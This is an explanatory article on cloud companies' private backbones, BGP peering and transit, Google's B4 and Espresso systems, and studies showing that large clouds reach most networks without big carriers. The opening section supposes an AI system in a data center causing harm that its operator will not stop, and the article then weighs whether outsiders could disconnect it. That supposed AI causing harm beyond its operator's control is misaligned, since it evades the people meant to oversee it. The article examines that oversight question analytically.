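# Private cloud backbones and who can cut off a data center

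## How traffic enters and leaves a cloud data center

A cloud data center is a building or campus full of servers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Almost all traffic in or out travels as pulses of light through optical fiber, thin strands of glass in cables under streets, fields and oceans. For much of the commercial internet's history, a company with a data center bought its connection to the world from telecommunications carriers. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers at global scale, now carry most of their traffic over networks they control. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each run a private backbone, a long-distance network that links the company's data centers to one another and to the places where it connects to other networks.

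This arrangement raises the question of whether anyone other than the cloud company could quickly disconnect a data center from the internet in an emergency. Criminals might have taken over machines inside it, or an AI system running there might be causing harm that the company cannot or will not stop. An outsider who can stop the traffic without the company's cooperation has leverage over the data center, and carriers once had a lot of it. A government order to the company does not give the same leverage, because it works only if the company's staff carry it out.

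A user's request to a cloud service has to cross from one organization's network into another's, but data copied between two of the cloud company's own data centers may never leave that company's network.

### Networks and the routes between them

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each called an autonomous system (AS). *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) gives the classic definition of an AS as a set of routers under a single technical administration. A router reads the destination address on each packet of data and forwards the packet along one of its links. A university's network or Deutsche Telekom's can be an AS, provided that it presents one coherent routing plan to its neighbors.

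Autonomous systems learn how to reach one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Two routers in neighboring networks open a session, and each announces the blocks of addresses to which it can deliver packets and the list of autonomous systems along the way. For example, when Microsoft announces the addresses of a service to a British broadband provider, the provider's routers learn where to send packets for that service. The provider can choose whether to repeat the announcement to its own neighbors, and much of the business between networks depends on that choice.

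Rekhter and colleagues list three ways a router can take back a route: it can send a message withdrawing the route, announce a different path to the same addresses, or close the session, which immediately removes every route the two routers had given each other. If the British provider's session with Microsoft closed and the provider had no other route, its customers' packets could not reach Microsoft, even if every server was running and every cable was intact.

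The network that holds the addresses can withdraw its routes to them from all its neighbors. A neighbor can only drop its own route and stop passing it on to others, which leaves the other neighbors' routes in place.

Networks connect mainly through transit or peering. In transit, one network pays another to carry its traffic to the whole internet, as when a regional hosting company pays a carrier. In peering, two networks exchange traffic only for themselves and their own customers. If Google peers with a broadband provider in Spain, the provider delivers Google's packets to its own subscribers but not to a separate network in Portugal. Peering is usually unpaid, but paid peering made up about 46% of incoming peering traffic at France's major providers in 2022, up from about 39% in 2017, according to BEREC (2024), the body of European telecoms regulators.

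Networks usually connect to each other in a shared building where many of them rent space. A site where a company's backbone meets other networks is called a point of presence (PoP); Google has more than 200 of them, according to Google Cloud's *Network Service Tiers overview*. Two networks that exchange a lot of traffic, as Meta and a large mobile operator might, run a dedicated cable between their routers, called a private network interconnect (PNI). At an internet exchange point (IXP), many networks plug into one shared switch or set of switches, so a small-town broadband provider can peer with dozens of others through a single port. Many exchanges also offer a route server, which lets that provider receive routes from all the participating networks over one BGP session instead of setting up a session with each.

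### A request from a user

Microsoft's description of its global network gives the example of someone in London who uses a service that runs in Tokyo. The request first crosses the user's access network (BT's, for example), which connects homes, phones and offices to the internet. A router there looks up the address and finds a nearby route to Microsoft, so the packet leaves the access network at one of Microsoft's points of presence (PoPs) in London. Microsoft's backbone then carries it through France and India to Japan, and the reply comes back the same way. This is called cold-potato routing because the company keeps the packet on its own network for as long as possible instead of handing it to another network at the first exit.

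A cloud company can choose how far to carry a packet on its own network, and Google charges more to carry it farther. For its Premium Tier, Google announces a customer's addresses on equal terms at PoPs worldwide, which encourages other networks to hand packets over close to the user. For the cheaper Standard Tier, it announces the addresses on its best terms only near the region where the customer's servers are, so the public internet carries packets more of the way.

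*Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet* (Arnold, He and colleagues, 2020) notes that traffic for Amazon's cloud customers, by contrast, enters and leaves Amazon's network near the data center by default. Amazon also sells services that keep traffic on its backbone for longer. Consistent with this default, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives each network that peers with it routes for only the nearest region or group of regions.

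With any of these choices, Google's network ends at the PoP, and a peering or transit network carries the traffic the rest of the way to the user. Unless the cloud company also owns the access network, another company's routers have to accept the packet.

BEREC surveyed European access providers about how traffic reaches them and got 113 usable replies, mostly about September and October 2023. The survey counts traffic from every source, not only the hyperscalers. Among the third of providers with the most incoming traffic, 37% of what subscribers received came over direct peering between two networks and 32% over transit. BEREC attributes part of that transit share to providers that get much of their traffic from a big transit carrier in the same corporate group.

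Another 27% came from caches, which are servers that content companies install inside the access network and fill with popular material such as video. At these providers, caches sent out about seven times as much traffic as they took in. A cache can serve the same film to thousands of people in place of a distant data center, but it helps much less with queries to a company's database or questions to an AI model, which normally have to travel to where the computing happens.

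### A copy between two data centers

Google keeps copies of users' email in more than one data center so that the mail stays available if one site has trouble. To make a copy, a server in the first data center sends the data to the routers at the edge of the site. Those routers pass it to the backbone, which carries it, perhaps across an ocean, to the second data center, where another server stores it. Google runs every router and server on that path. The copy never enters an access network and does not need an exchange or a transit provider.

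*B4*, a 2013 paper by Jain, Kumar and other Google engineers, describes two separate long-distance networks. One carried traffic to and from users and peered with the rest of the internet. The other, B4, connected only data centers. It carried copies of user data, requests from programs in one place for data stored in another, and the bulk updates that kept many sites in sync. B4 also used BGP, with each cluster of servers acting as its own autonomous system and exchanging routes with the backbone. But Google ran both ends of those sessions, so no outsider had a route to withdraw.

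The other cloud companies describe the same separation. Microsoft says that traffic between its data centers never travels over the public internet. *AWS Public IP to AWS Public IP Traffic*, a page on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post, says that packets travelling between two points on Amazon's network stay on that network, except for traffic to or from its regions in China. Google Cloud is slightly more guarded, saying that it designs its network to keep traffic between customers' machines on Google's own links, even when the machines use public addresses.

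Outsiders can do little to check these statements, because traffic that never crosses into another network does not show up in public routing data. The statements also describe routing, not who owns the cables, so a packet can stay on Google's network while traveling through fiber that belongs to Verizon.

### Who owns the glass, who lights it, who decides the routes

Optical fiber carries traffic only when equipment at both ends sends and receives light. Carriers often lease or sell dark fiber, which is fiber without that equipment. If Microsoft leases a dark strand between two cities, it installs its own equipment to send light through the carrier's fiber. Whoever configures the routers decides what traffic uses the strand. Different companies can therefore control the fiber, the optical equipment, and the routing on a single link.

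| Arrangement | Owns the glass | Lights it | Decides the routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own cable | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Leased dark fiber | Carrier | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Leased capacity on fiber that a carrier has lit | Carrier | Carrier | Cloud company |
| Transit | Carrier, or a firm it leases from | Carrier | Carrier, once it has accepted the packet |

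American law has had to deal with the split between owning a fiber and sending light through it. *Is Dark Fiber a Regulated Service?* (2014), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, recounts that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, found that a company leasing out dark fiber "still owns, maintains, and repairs the fiber". In a case about local phone companies, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that the tenants did not supply, install or maintain the cable, but had exclusive use of the strands they leased and had to bring powered equipment capable of lighting them. Some contracts go further and give the buyer exclusive use of particular strands for most of the fiber's remaining economic life. The carrier's ownership then seems to mean rather little, though the carrier may still employ the repair crews.

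Hyperscalers still use these arrangements. Verizon has a billion-dollar agreement to supply Google with fiber, using existing routes when possible and building new ones where necessary. Barros notes in *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* that Verizon can provide the capacity dark or lit.

To disconnect a data center, a carrier that leases out dark fiber would have to cut off the strand itself, because it has no BGP session with the tenant to close on that strand and no control over which packets use it. Losing the strand would interrupt copying between data centers as well as user requests, unless the tenant had another path. A transit carrier can stop announcing a customer's addresses within minutes, but this doesn't affect traffic that wouldn't have passed through its routers anyway.

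### The older hierarchy, and why carriers had leverage

Arnold and colleagues describe the conventional picture of the internet as a set of tiers. The bottom tier consisted of edge networks (access providers, businesses, universities and hosting companies). They bought transit from larger networks, many of which bought transit from still larger ones. The Tier-1 carriers at the top bought transit from no one. Each reached the whole internet through its own customers and through unpaid peering with the other Tier-1 carriers. Because all the Tier-1 carriers interconnected, the networks below them were also connected to one another. The big regional and global transit sellers just below the Tier-1 carriers are called Tier-2 carriers.

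In that system, a request typically went up from a broadband provider to its transit provider, and perhaps to a Tier-1 carrier above that. It then crossed to another carrier and went down through that carrier's customers to the server. Researchers who model the internet assume that a path goes up, crosses at most one peering link and then goes down, because a network gains nothing by carrying traffic between two others when neither pays it.

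This made the transit provider hard to avoid. A hosting company with no peering was reachable only because the one or two carriers it paid announced its addresses to everybody else. If they stopped, no other network had a route to it. Obosyan, who heads a broadband provider in the country of Georgia, writes in the 2026 article *The Internet's New Builders* that backbone carriers were then at the strategic center of international connectivity. Obosyan adds that content and cloud networks now account for about three quarters of the demand for international bandwidth.

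Carriers did use this power. McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several major botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. Complaints to McColo had achieved little. In November 2008 its two connectivity providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, both withdrew service after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation, and McColo went offline. They acted without a court order or McColo's agreement. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) cites reports that spam fell to as little as a third of its earlier level, and found a clear drop in the mail reaching a British provider with about 150,000 customers.

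McColo's disconnection nearly failed. On the Saturday of that week, according to Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, McColo found a bandwidth reseller that connected it to another carrier, Telia, and the botnets began sending spam again. That one connection undid the first two carriers' cutoff until Telia cancelled the routing hours later.

The following year, a court required providers to refuse service to a hosting company called Pricewert, also known as 3FN. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, had accused Pricewert in June 2009 of knowingly serving criminals. A federal judge ordered its upstream providers and the data centers that housed its servers to stop serving it, and they did. The order worked without Pricewert's cooperation because other companies controlled the routes and the buildings.

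A hyperscaler owns many of its buildings, runs its own backbone, and connects to far more networks than McColo did. McColo had two providers and no network of its own to carry its traffic to a third. Microsoft reports connections to more than 4,000 other networks in more than 175 locations. Losing one connection does not necessarily cut off the traffic that used it. Google, for example, warns its Standard Tier customers that during a network event their outbound packets may leave by a different exit, perhaps in another region.

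## How much of the internet the clouds reach without large carriers

A company that connects directly to thousands of networks can still depend on a few carriers if most of those networks are small and it can reach the rest of the internet only through the carriers. Researchers have measured this dependence since 2007.

### Early signs of a flatter internet

In autumn 2007, Gill, Arlitt and colleagues traced the paths from 50 servers in 30 countries to the 20 most popular websites. They used traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a packet passes on its way to a destination. *The Flattening Internet Topology* (2008) reports that at least 30 of the 50 paths to each of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo crossed no Tier-1 carrier. Microsoft connected to at least 24 other networks and Google to at least 23, while MySpace connected to six and Facebook seemed to meet other networks only around San Francisco.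 Gill and colleagues thought the dot-com crash might partly explain why companies bypassed the large carriers. Several carriers had gone bankrupt, which made relying on them look risky and left cheap fiber for sale.

Fifty paths is a small sample, and counting paths doesn't show how much traffic uses them. *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic* (Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues, 2010) measured traffic using data from 3,095 routers at 110 network operators between July 2007 and July 2009. The researchers believed this covered more than a quarter of all traffic between networks. By the end of the study, most of that traffic flowed directly between content companies and the networks that served their users. Google's share had risen from about 1% to more than 5%, and the company had moved most of its search and video traffic off transit providers and onto its own fiber and direct links. Google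 had direct connections to 65% of the operators in the study.

But some big carriers were growing too. The largest, which Labovitz and colleagues call ISP A, grew from 5.8% of traffic between networks in 2007 to 9.4% in 2009, partly because it sold transit to large content companies.

Later studies of the routing map were just as mixed. Shavitt and Weinsberg (2012), in *Topological Trends of Internet Content Providers*, followed the map for five years and found that content companies became more central as Tier-1 carriers lost dominance. *Shaping the Internet* (2018), which covered ten years of growth in internet exchanges, found fewer Tier-1 carriers over time on the paths it traced, although most of the links were still transit. By contrast, *The (thin) Bridges of AS Connectivity* (2017) scored networks by how often traffic crosses them on the way to arbitrary addresses, and found that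 the Tier-1 carriers' scores held steady or rose between 2004 and 2017. Its explanation is that exchanges let networks keep local traffic local and fetch popular content directly, but reaching distant places still takes a carrier with an international network.

These findings can all be true, because an average over the whole internet is a poor guide to a company as well connected as Google. Chiu and colleagues reported in 2015 that Google connected directly to networks hosting more than 60% of the address blocks used by end users (quoted in *ex uno pluria*, 2017).

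### Finding the links that public data misses

Much of what researchers know about the routing map comes from monitors that collect BGP announcements from networks willing to share them. These monitors detect transit links well but often miss peering links. A network normally passes on routes learned from a peer only to its own customers, so a monitor can detect a peering link only from inside one of the two peers or one of their direct or indirect customers. The clouds peer with thousands of small networks that have no monitor.

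Arnold and colleagues got around this by measuring from inside the clouds' networks. They rented virtual machines (software-based computers) in 12 Google, 20 Amazon, 11 Microsoft and 6 IBM locations. From each, they ran traceroutes to every block of addresses reachable under IPv4, the older and more widely used addressing system. When the last router in Google's network came right before a router in, say, a Spanish broadband provider's network, they recorded a link between the two companies. They ignored everything farther along the path, where traceroute is less reliable.

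They then added these links to a September 2020 map from CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego that uses BGP data to infer which networks are customers and which are peers. They classified the new links as peering because transit links are rarely missing from the public data.

The public map alone showed 818 neighbors for Google, and adding the traceroutes raised the count to 7,757. Microsoft's count rose from 315 to 3,580, Amazon's from 333 to 1,389, and IBM's from 3,027 to 3,702. The public map had missed about nine in ten of Google's and Microsoft's neighbors, which made both companies look much more dependent on the big carriers than they were.

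Arnold and colleagues asked all four companies to check the results, and Google and Microsoft did. About 15% of the neighbors inferred for Google were wrong, as were about 11% of those inferred for Microsoft. The method also missed 21% of Microsoft's real neighbors; Google could not give an exact figure. Most of the neighbors missed for Microsoft were peers it reached through exchanges' route servers, and such peers handle only 18% of its traffic. Correcting Microsoft's count for both kinds of error gives roughly 4,000 neighbors, close to the number of connections the company advertises.

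An earlier version of the method was much less accurate, and about half of the neighbors it inferred were false. The main cause was an assumption that a single silent router between the cloud and the next identifiable network could not belong to a third network. It often did, so the researchers began discarding those traceroutes. They also applied the improved method to Amazon and IBM, but nobody checked those results in the same way.

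### Deleting the carriers

Arnold and colleagues used the map to simulate what happens when a cloud company announces its addresses. Each simulated network passes the announcement on only where a customer would pay for the traffic. They counted a network as reached if it received the announcement, then deleted carriers from the map and counted again.

In a small invented internet, a cloud company buys transit from carrier P and peers with carrier A (a Tier-1), carrier B (a Tier-2) and a broadband provider. Four other networks connect to these providers.

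| Network | How it connects | Loses its route when the simulation deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Customer of carrier P | Carrier P |
| Bank | Customer of carrier A; peers with the broadband provider | Carrier A |
| Mobile operator | Customer of carrier B and of the broadband provider | Keeps its route |
| University | Customer of the broadband provider | Keeps its route |

At the start, the cloud reaches all eight networks: three carriers, the broadband provider and the four in the table. Deleting carrier P removes P and the hosting company, leaving six. Deleting carrier A removes A and the bank, leaving four. The bank still has a link to the broadband provider, but the cloud can't reach it that way because the broadband provider won't carry traffic between two of its peers for free. Deleting carrier B removes only B, since the mobile operator has a second supplier. The cloud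 can still reach three of the eight networks, or 37.5%.

That final number is what Arnold and colleagues call hierarchy-free reachability. They write it as

`reach(o, I \ P_o \ T1 \ T2)`

Here *o* is the network making the announcement, *I* is the full map of the internet, and the backslash means "without". *P_o* stands for that network's own transit providers, *T1* for the Tier-1 carriers and *T2* for the Tier-2 carriers. The expression gives the set of networks that still receive a route, and the score is the number of networks in that set.

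On the real map, Google lost its route to only 174 of 69,488 networks without its three transit providers. Without the Tier-1 carriers as well, it reached 62,439 networks, and without the Tier-2 carriers too, it reached 58,922. Amazon reached fewer networks at each stage because it had 20 transit providers and fewer peers. Its total dropped to 62,831, then 57,096, then 50,867.

The researchers ran the same calculation on a map from September 2015, using the traceroutes that Chiu and colleagues had collected.

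| Cloud | Share of networks reached, 2015 | Share reached, 2020 | Networks reached, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 81.7% | 86.9% | 58,922 |
| Microsoft | 62.6% | 84.6% | 57,357 |
| IBM | 71.8% | 82.2% | 55,714 |
| Amazon | 57.7% | 75.0% | 50,867 |

By 2020, only two networks scored higher than Google, the carriers Level 3 and Hurricane Electric. Some of the carriers supposedly at the top of the hierarchy did far worse than the clouds. Sprint, a Tier-1 carrier, ranked 2,978th and could reach a little under half of all networks without the other large carriers.

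The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper's abstract puts all four clouds at "over 76%" of the internet, but its results give Amazon 75.0%. The 2020 percentages also imply a total of about 67,800 networks, but the text gives 69,488. The larger total lowers each cloud's share by about two points, to 84.8% for Google and 73.2% for Amazon. With either total, all four clouds reach most of the internet without large carriers.

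Microsoft's 22-point rise calls for more caution because the 2015 data had no traceroutes from inside Microsoft. Its score for that year relies on the public map, which in 2020 missed about 90% of its neighbors. Much of the apparent rise may therefore come from links that already existed in 2015 but were missing from the map. The other three clouds probably gained somewhat more than the table shows, because the older traceroutes likely contained more false neighbors, which would have inflated their 2015 scores.

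These results suggest that a carrier would have difficulty cutting off a data center. If a single transit provider dropped Google, almost every network would still have another route to it. Even if every large carrier in the world dropped Google at once, which would require a few dozen companies under many different governments to act together, most networks could still exchange packets with it.

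Without the large carriers, most of the clouds still wouldn't depend heavily on any single network. Arnold and colleagues calculated each cloud's reliance on each remaining network by adding up the share of best paths to each destination that crossed it. Google's highest score was equivalent to about 717 networks, or roughly 1% of those it could reach. Amazon was the exception, relying on a single Brazilian network to reach the equivalent of 5,890 others.

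One small drawback of dropping transit providers is weaker protection against route leaks, in which a network mistakenly announces another network's addresses and draws in its traffic. In simulated leaks, Google was much better protected than a randomly chosen network because it had many direct links. Yet its protection was slightly weaker in 2020 than in 2015, although it had gained more than a thousand neighbors. Google had turned some of its providers into peers, and networks prefer routes from their customers to routes from their peers. Those carriers were therefore more likely to choose a false route if it came from a customer.

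### What the count leaves out

Hierarchy-free reachability weights every network equally, so a bank with its own AS number counts as much as a national broadband provider. Several of the carriers that the simulation deletes, including Comcast, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom, also sell internet access to households. Deleting Comcast cuts off its subscribers but barely changes the score. The share of *users* that Google could reach without the large carriers might therefore be well below 86.9%. However, Google, Microsoft and IBM concentrate their peering on access networks, so the smaller networks they fail to reach are less likely to have many users.

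In the one result they weighted by users, Arnold and colleagues found that about 62% of internet users in 2020 were on networks that connected directly to Google, up from 57% in 2015. The figure was 19% for IBM and 18% for Amazon, both slightly lower than in 2015. Traffic to other users has to cross at least one network in between. So although Amazon could reach three quarters of networks without the large carriers, it would depend on smaller networks to carry its traffic to most users.

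The score also ignores capacity. Suppose a broadband provider normally receives 400 gigabits per second from a cloud through a Tier-1 carrier, and its only other path can carry 20. The provider would still count as reached in the simulation, even though most of its customers would find the service unusable. A coordinated cutoff by the large carriers could therefore do a lot of damage without removing many routes. Arnold and colleagues accept that transit still gives the clouds "critical redundancy". Only the clouds and their neighboring networks know how much spare capacity the clouds have on their other links.

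The large carriers together had sites in more than a dozen places where none of the four clouds did, and a bigger presence in South America, Africa and the Middle East. This fits the finding in *The (thin) Bridges of AS Connectivity* that carriers remain important for reaching remote places. A worldwide average of 87% could hide countries that a cloud has few ways to reach without the large carriers.

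Packets also don't always take the simulated route. The real path was among those the model predicted for 92% of the usable traceroutes from Google, but only 73% of those from Amazon. Amazon's figure is probably lower because Amazon by default hands traffic off near the data center, so a machine in one region can't use a peer that connects only in another. The simulation treats all of Amazon's neighbors as available to every data center, which probably overstates how much of the internet Amazon can reach without large carriers.

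Meta is missing because it doesn't rent out virtual machines as the other companies do, so the researchers couldn't run traceroutes from inside its network. They warn that public data may miss up to 90% of the peering links of networks like Facebook's. A low score for Meta on a map built from that data would mean very little. Its real position may be closer to Google's than to Amazon's, given how much of its traffic goes to ordinary users.

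These figures are old, and no study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the full method, so there is no current figure to compare with Google's 86.9%. The closest follow-up is *metAScritic* (Salamatian, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes three researchers from the 2020 study. The team repeated the traceroutes from inside Google only and used them to help test a system that predicts hidden links between networks in six metropolitan areas. Public data showed 13,000 links among the networks they examined. The team measured more than 86,000 and predicted more than 368,000.

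Even with all those links on the map, 83.5% of the best paths in the simulation still went through a transit provider, down from 89.3% on the public map. These were paths to networks of every kind, most of them far smaller than a cloud company. An ordinary network in 2024 still depended on carriers for most of its paths, which makes the clouds' independence look even more unusual.

*Tiered Cloud Routing* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how Amazon, Microsoft and Google deliver traffic when a customer chooses between the company's own backbone and the public internet, and how well each option performs.

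Deleting a carrier from a routing map does not remove its cables either. If the simulation deleted Verizon's network, Google's score would still include every network that Google reaches over fiber Verizon supplies.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026) point out in *Disjoint in Name Only* that two paths with no network in common may still run through the same building, underground conduit or stretch of coast. They compared the sites that 47 large operators list publicly. A typical pair of operators from the same region shared some buildings, while a typical pair from different regions shared none. The lists can't show which building a particular packet passes through. But Google has far fewer points of presence than it had neighbors in the 2020 data, so many of those neighbors must connect to it at the same sites.

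## Google's private backbone

Google connects directly to thousands of other networks, which gives it many routes to the rest of the internet. Its own software chooses among these routes and sets the path that packets take across the backbone. Papers that Google's engineers have published since 2013 describe this software in enough detail to work out roughly what would happen if a carrier refused Google's traffic.

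For most of that time Google ran two backbones. B4 links Google's data centers to one another. B2 links the data centers to the PoPs where Google connects to other networks, and through them to users. B4 is the bigger one. *B4 and After* (Hong, Mandal and colleagues, 2018) reports that B4's traffic grew a hundredfold in five years, doubling about every nine months, and that B4 had 33 sites by January 2018.

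### How B4 assigns traffic to links

On an ordinary long-distance network, each router computes its own routes from information that other routers send it. The operator leaves much of the capacity idle so that traffic still fits when a link or router fails. Jain and colleagues put typical link use at 30–40%, so operators pay for two to three times the capacity they would need if every link ran full.

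Google could run B4 closer to full capacity because it controlled the programs sending the traffic as well as the network. Most of the traffic came from large copying jobs, which could slow down for a while without much harm. B4 also had few enough sites that one system could plan the paths between all of them. By 2013 its links ran at an average of about 70% of capacity over long periods, and the busiest ran at nearly 100%.

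To plan centrally, Google moved most decisions off the switches and onto ordinary servers, an approach called software-defined networking. Google built its own switches because no switch on the market gave outside software enough control. A central program, the traffic engineering server, repeats the same loop all day.

The loop starts with a system called Bandwidth Enforcer, which measures how much data each application is trying to send between each pair of sites. The traffic engineering server combines these measurements with a map of the network, which treats each site as a single point and all the parallel links between two sites as one link. In late 2012 the map had 16 sites. Simplifying the map this way reduces the server's work a lot, because the network changed 286 times a day on average, but only seven of those changes added or removed a whole connection between two sites.

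Next, the server divides the capacity. Google's staff give each application a weight that reflects its priority. In the simplest case, an application's bandwidth on a crowded link is

`bandwidth = min(weight × s, demand)`

Here *s* is the same number for every application on the link. The server starts *s* at zero and raises it until the link is full. The bandwidth given to an application with a weight of 10 grows ten times as fast as that given to one with a weight of 1, but stops growing once the application has all it requested. When a link fills, the server looks for the next-best path for any traffic that still needs bandwidth.

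Finally, the server sends the plan to controllers at each site, which program the switches through a protocol called OpenFlow. The first switch wraps each packet in an extra header that identifies its path. Switches along the way read that header, and one at the far end removes it. The controllers set up a new path at every site along it before sending traffic that way, since packets would otherwise reach switches that have no instructions for them. Bandwidth Enforcer also calculates sending limits for the edge of the network, so most excess traffic waits there instead of congesting the links.

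In late 2012 the server ran this calculation about 540 times a day, both on a regular schedule and whenever the map changed. Each run took 0.3 seconds on average.

### What happens when a link fails

Suppose three data centers, A, B and C, are linked in a triangle, and each link can carry 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). Site A has three kinds of data to send.

| Traffic | Weight | Demand | With all three links | After link A–B fails |
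|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of users' email, A to B | 10 | 40 Gbps | 40 direct | 40 through C |
| Data for a program running at C, A to C | 5 | 30 Gbps | 30 direct | 30 direct |
| Search index updates, A to B | 1 | 80 Gbps | 60 direct, 20 through C | 30 through C |

When all three links are working, the network can carry all the traffic. The email copies and index updates together need 120 Gbps, which is more than link A–B can carry, so the server sends 20 Gbps of the index updates through C.

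When A–B fails, site A loses half of its outgoing capacity, and all the data leaving it has to use link A–C. The server raises *s* again from zero. The email copies still reach their full 40 Gbps when *s* is 4, and the program's data reaches 30 Gbps when *s* is 6. The link fills up when *s* is 30, which leaves the index updates with 30 Gbps. The other 50 Gbps of updates have to wait.

Real connections between sites consist of many parallel links, so most failures are milder than this one. In a test by Jain and colleagues, a single link failure interrupted traffic for only about 4 milliseconds, because the switches next to the link stopped using it without waiting for the central server. When a switch partway along a path failed, the interruption lasted 3.3 seconds, because a neighboring switch had to rewrite its entries for many paths, one after another.

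The server's calculation doesn't depend on why a link failed. It would produce the same new plan whether a digger cut the cable or a carrier switched off a strand that it leased to Google, because the missing capacity would be the same.

By 2018 B4 also carried traffic with much stricter requirements than copies of a search index. According to Hong and colleagues, search ads and web pages needed both the connection and the promised bandwidth to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows them to fall short for about four minutes in 30 days. The target for copies of the search index and logs was 99%, which allows about seven hours. Bulk transfers had no target. An outsider who took away part of B4's capacity would mostly delay the traffic with the lowest targets or none.

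B4 can also run without central traffic engineering. Its switches keep a second set of routes from ordinary routing protocols, and Google's staff can fall back on those by turning off central traffic engineering, an option Jain and colleagues call a "big red button". Google's staff used it during a serious outage that began when someone accidentally gave a new switch the same ID as an existing one. The duplicate ID led to an overload of the control software at B4's biggest site. Traffic already crossing the site on planned paths kept moving because the switches kept their last instructions, but the traffic engineering server couldn't set up new paths there. To recover, operators moved all traffic away from the site, turned off central traffic engineering and restarted the controllers.

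### How Espresso picks an exit

B2 was a more conventional network, with routers from outside vendors and no central planner for its internal paths. Google prioritized reliability in B2 because it carried traffic to users and had to work with other companies' equipment. But conventional routers gave Google little control over where traffic left its network. A router normally chooses an exit by applying BGP's rules to a packet's destination, so a video and a search result going to the same household leave by the same link even if that link is congested.

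*Taking the Edge off with Espresso* (Yap, Motiwala and colleagues, 2017) describes Espresso, the system Google built to exchange traffic with other networks. At the time, Google exchanged traffic with broadband providers in more than 70 metropolitan areas. At an Espresso site, ordinary servers perform most of the functions of a large router. They run the BGP sessions with neighboring networks and store the full table of internet routes. A server also labels each outgoing packet with the exit it should use. The switch that connects to the other networks reads the label and sends the packet out through the matching port.

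A global controller decides which exits the servers should use. It collects the routes that neighbors announce worldwide, along with measurements of how full each link is and how quickly data reaches users. It then ranks the exits for each site, block of user addresses and class of traffic.

The controller places the most important traffic first. Suppose Google has 300 Gbps of video for a broadband provider in Spain, and the best link to that provider has room for 200. The controller puts 200 Gbps on that link and the other 100 on the next-best exit, which may be in another city. Yap and colleagues found that this overflow let Google serve 13% more user traffic at peak times, on average. More than 70% of the overflow left through a different metropolitan area. For a few providers with very little capacity, over half of their traffic came from somewhere other than the best location.

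The controller can also react to trouble inside another company's network. At one broadband provider, the average time between interruptions in Google's videos rose from 4.6 to 12.5 minutes after Google began moving traffic away from slow paths. The links between Google and that provider weren't congested, so the problem was inside the provider's network.

The global controller changes its plan slowly to avoid constantly shifting traffic around the world, so each Espresso site has local controllers that handle sudden failures. These act on reports of problems, such as a neighbor withdrawing a route, before new instructions from the global controller.

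### If a carrier stops accepting Google's traffic

A carrier that wanted to stop carrying Google's traffic could close its BGP sessions with Google or withdraw its routes. Yap and colleagues describe an example in which Google splits an application's traffic to one block of addresses evenly between two exits, and the neighbor at the first exit withdraws its route. The local controller removes that exit from the servers' lists, and all of the traffic leaves through the second. If the list has no exits left, the servers use the best remaining route from ordinary BGP. The global controller can later spread the load over more exits, including exits in other cities.

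The carrier could instead keep announcing its routes but drop Google's packets. This would probably take longer to work around, because no withdrawn route would alert the local controller. But the servers would report that data was no longer getting through, and the global controller already moves traffic away from paths with that problem. If the carrier also dropped the BGP messages on the link, the session would fail and Google would stop using that exit.

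Google's software handles a carrier's refusal to carry traffic the same way it handles a broken router. Nobody at Google has to negotiate with the carrier, or even know that it refused on purpose, before the software reroutes the traffic.

Google has twice run something like this experiment by accident. Once, an operator pushed a faulty configuration that ruled out every Espresso device as an exit. Google's other peering routers had enough spare capacity to take over, and users noticed little. Another time, a bug stopped the control software at all of Espresso's pilot sites, and the traffic moved to other sites with no visible effect on users. Both accidents happened while Espresso carried only part of Google's traffic; even in 2017 it carried only about 22% of what Google sent to the internet. The accidents therefore show that Google could lose many exits at once with little effect on users,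 but they don't show what would happen if it lost most of them.

The software also can't create a path that doesn't exist. If a broadband provider refused Google's packets on every link, Google couldn't reach that provider's subscribers through any exit. If several large carriers refused at the same time, the remaining exits might not have enough capacity for all the traffic, and the controller would have to favor the most important classes.

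Espresso chooses exits only for packets leaving Google. Other networks choose how users' requests reach Google, based on the routes Google announces. If a carrier stopped passing on those announcements, networks that had been using it would need another route to Google. Judging by the reachability figures from 2020, most of them have one.

Google can drop a neighboring network much more effectively than that network can drop Google. An engineer can click a button to withdraw all the routes for one peer, which took about four seconds on average when Yap and colleagues measured it. Google then uses its other exits, but a broadband provider might lose its only direct link to Google.

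### Premium and Standard Tier

Customers who rent Google's servers can choose how much of this network their traffic uses. With Premium Tier, requests and replies stay on the backbone for as much of the trip as possible. With Standard Tier, Google hands replies to another network near the data center, and that network carries them most of the way.

The choice of tier affects who could interrupt the traffic. Suppose a company runs a shopping site in one of Google's European regions and has customers in Brazil. On Premium Tier, a carrier that refused its traffic in Europe might not matter, because the packets would cross the Atlantic on Google's network and leave it in South America. On Standard Tier, the packets would leave Google's network in Europe and depend on other companies' networks to reach Brazil. Google could still pick another carrier, but only one that connects to its network near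 that European region.

Premium Tier isn't always faster. *Footprint and Performance of Large Cloud Networks*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, measured packet travel times between users around the world and Google's servers in Western Europe in 2019 and 2020. Users in the Americas, Europe and Oceania generally got quicker replies on Premium Tier, but users in Asia got much slower ones.

The reason was that Google's backbone had no direct connection between Asia and Europe at the time. Premium Tier packets had to go through the United States, while Standard Tier packets could take a carrier's shorter, direct route. Differences in path length accounted for a little under half of the variation in delay among the Asian users. Google's network has grown a lot since then, so the same users might get different results today.

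### When the control software stopped

Serious failures of the network can start inside Google. On June 2, 2019, four of Google Cloud's regions, three in North America and one in South America, became unreachable for hours. Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage to its own maintenance software; no carrier had refused Google's traffic.

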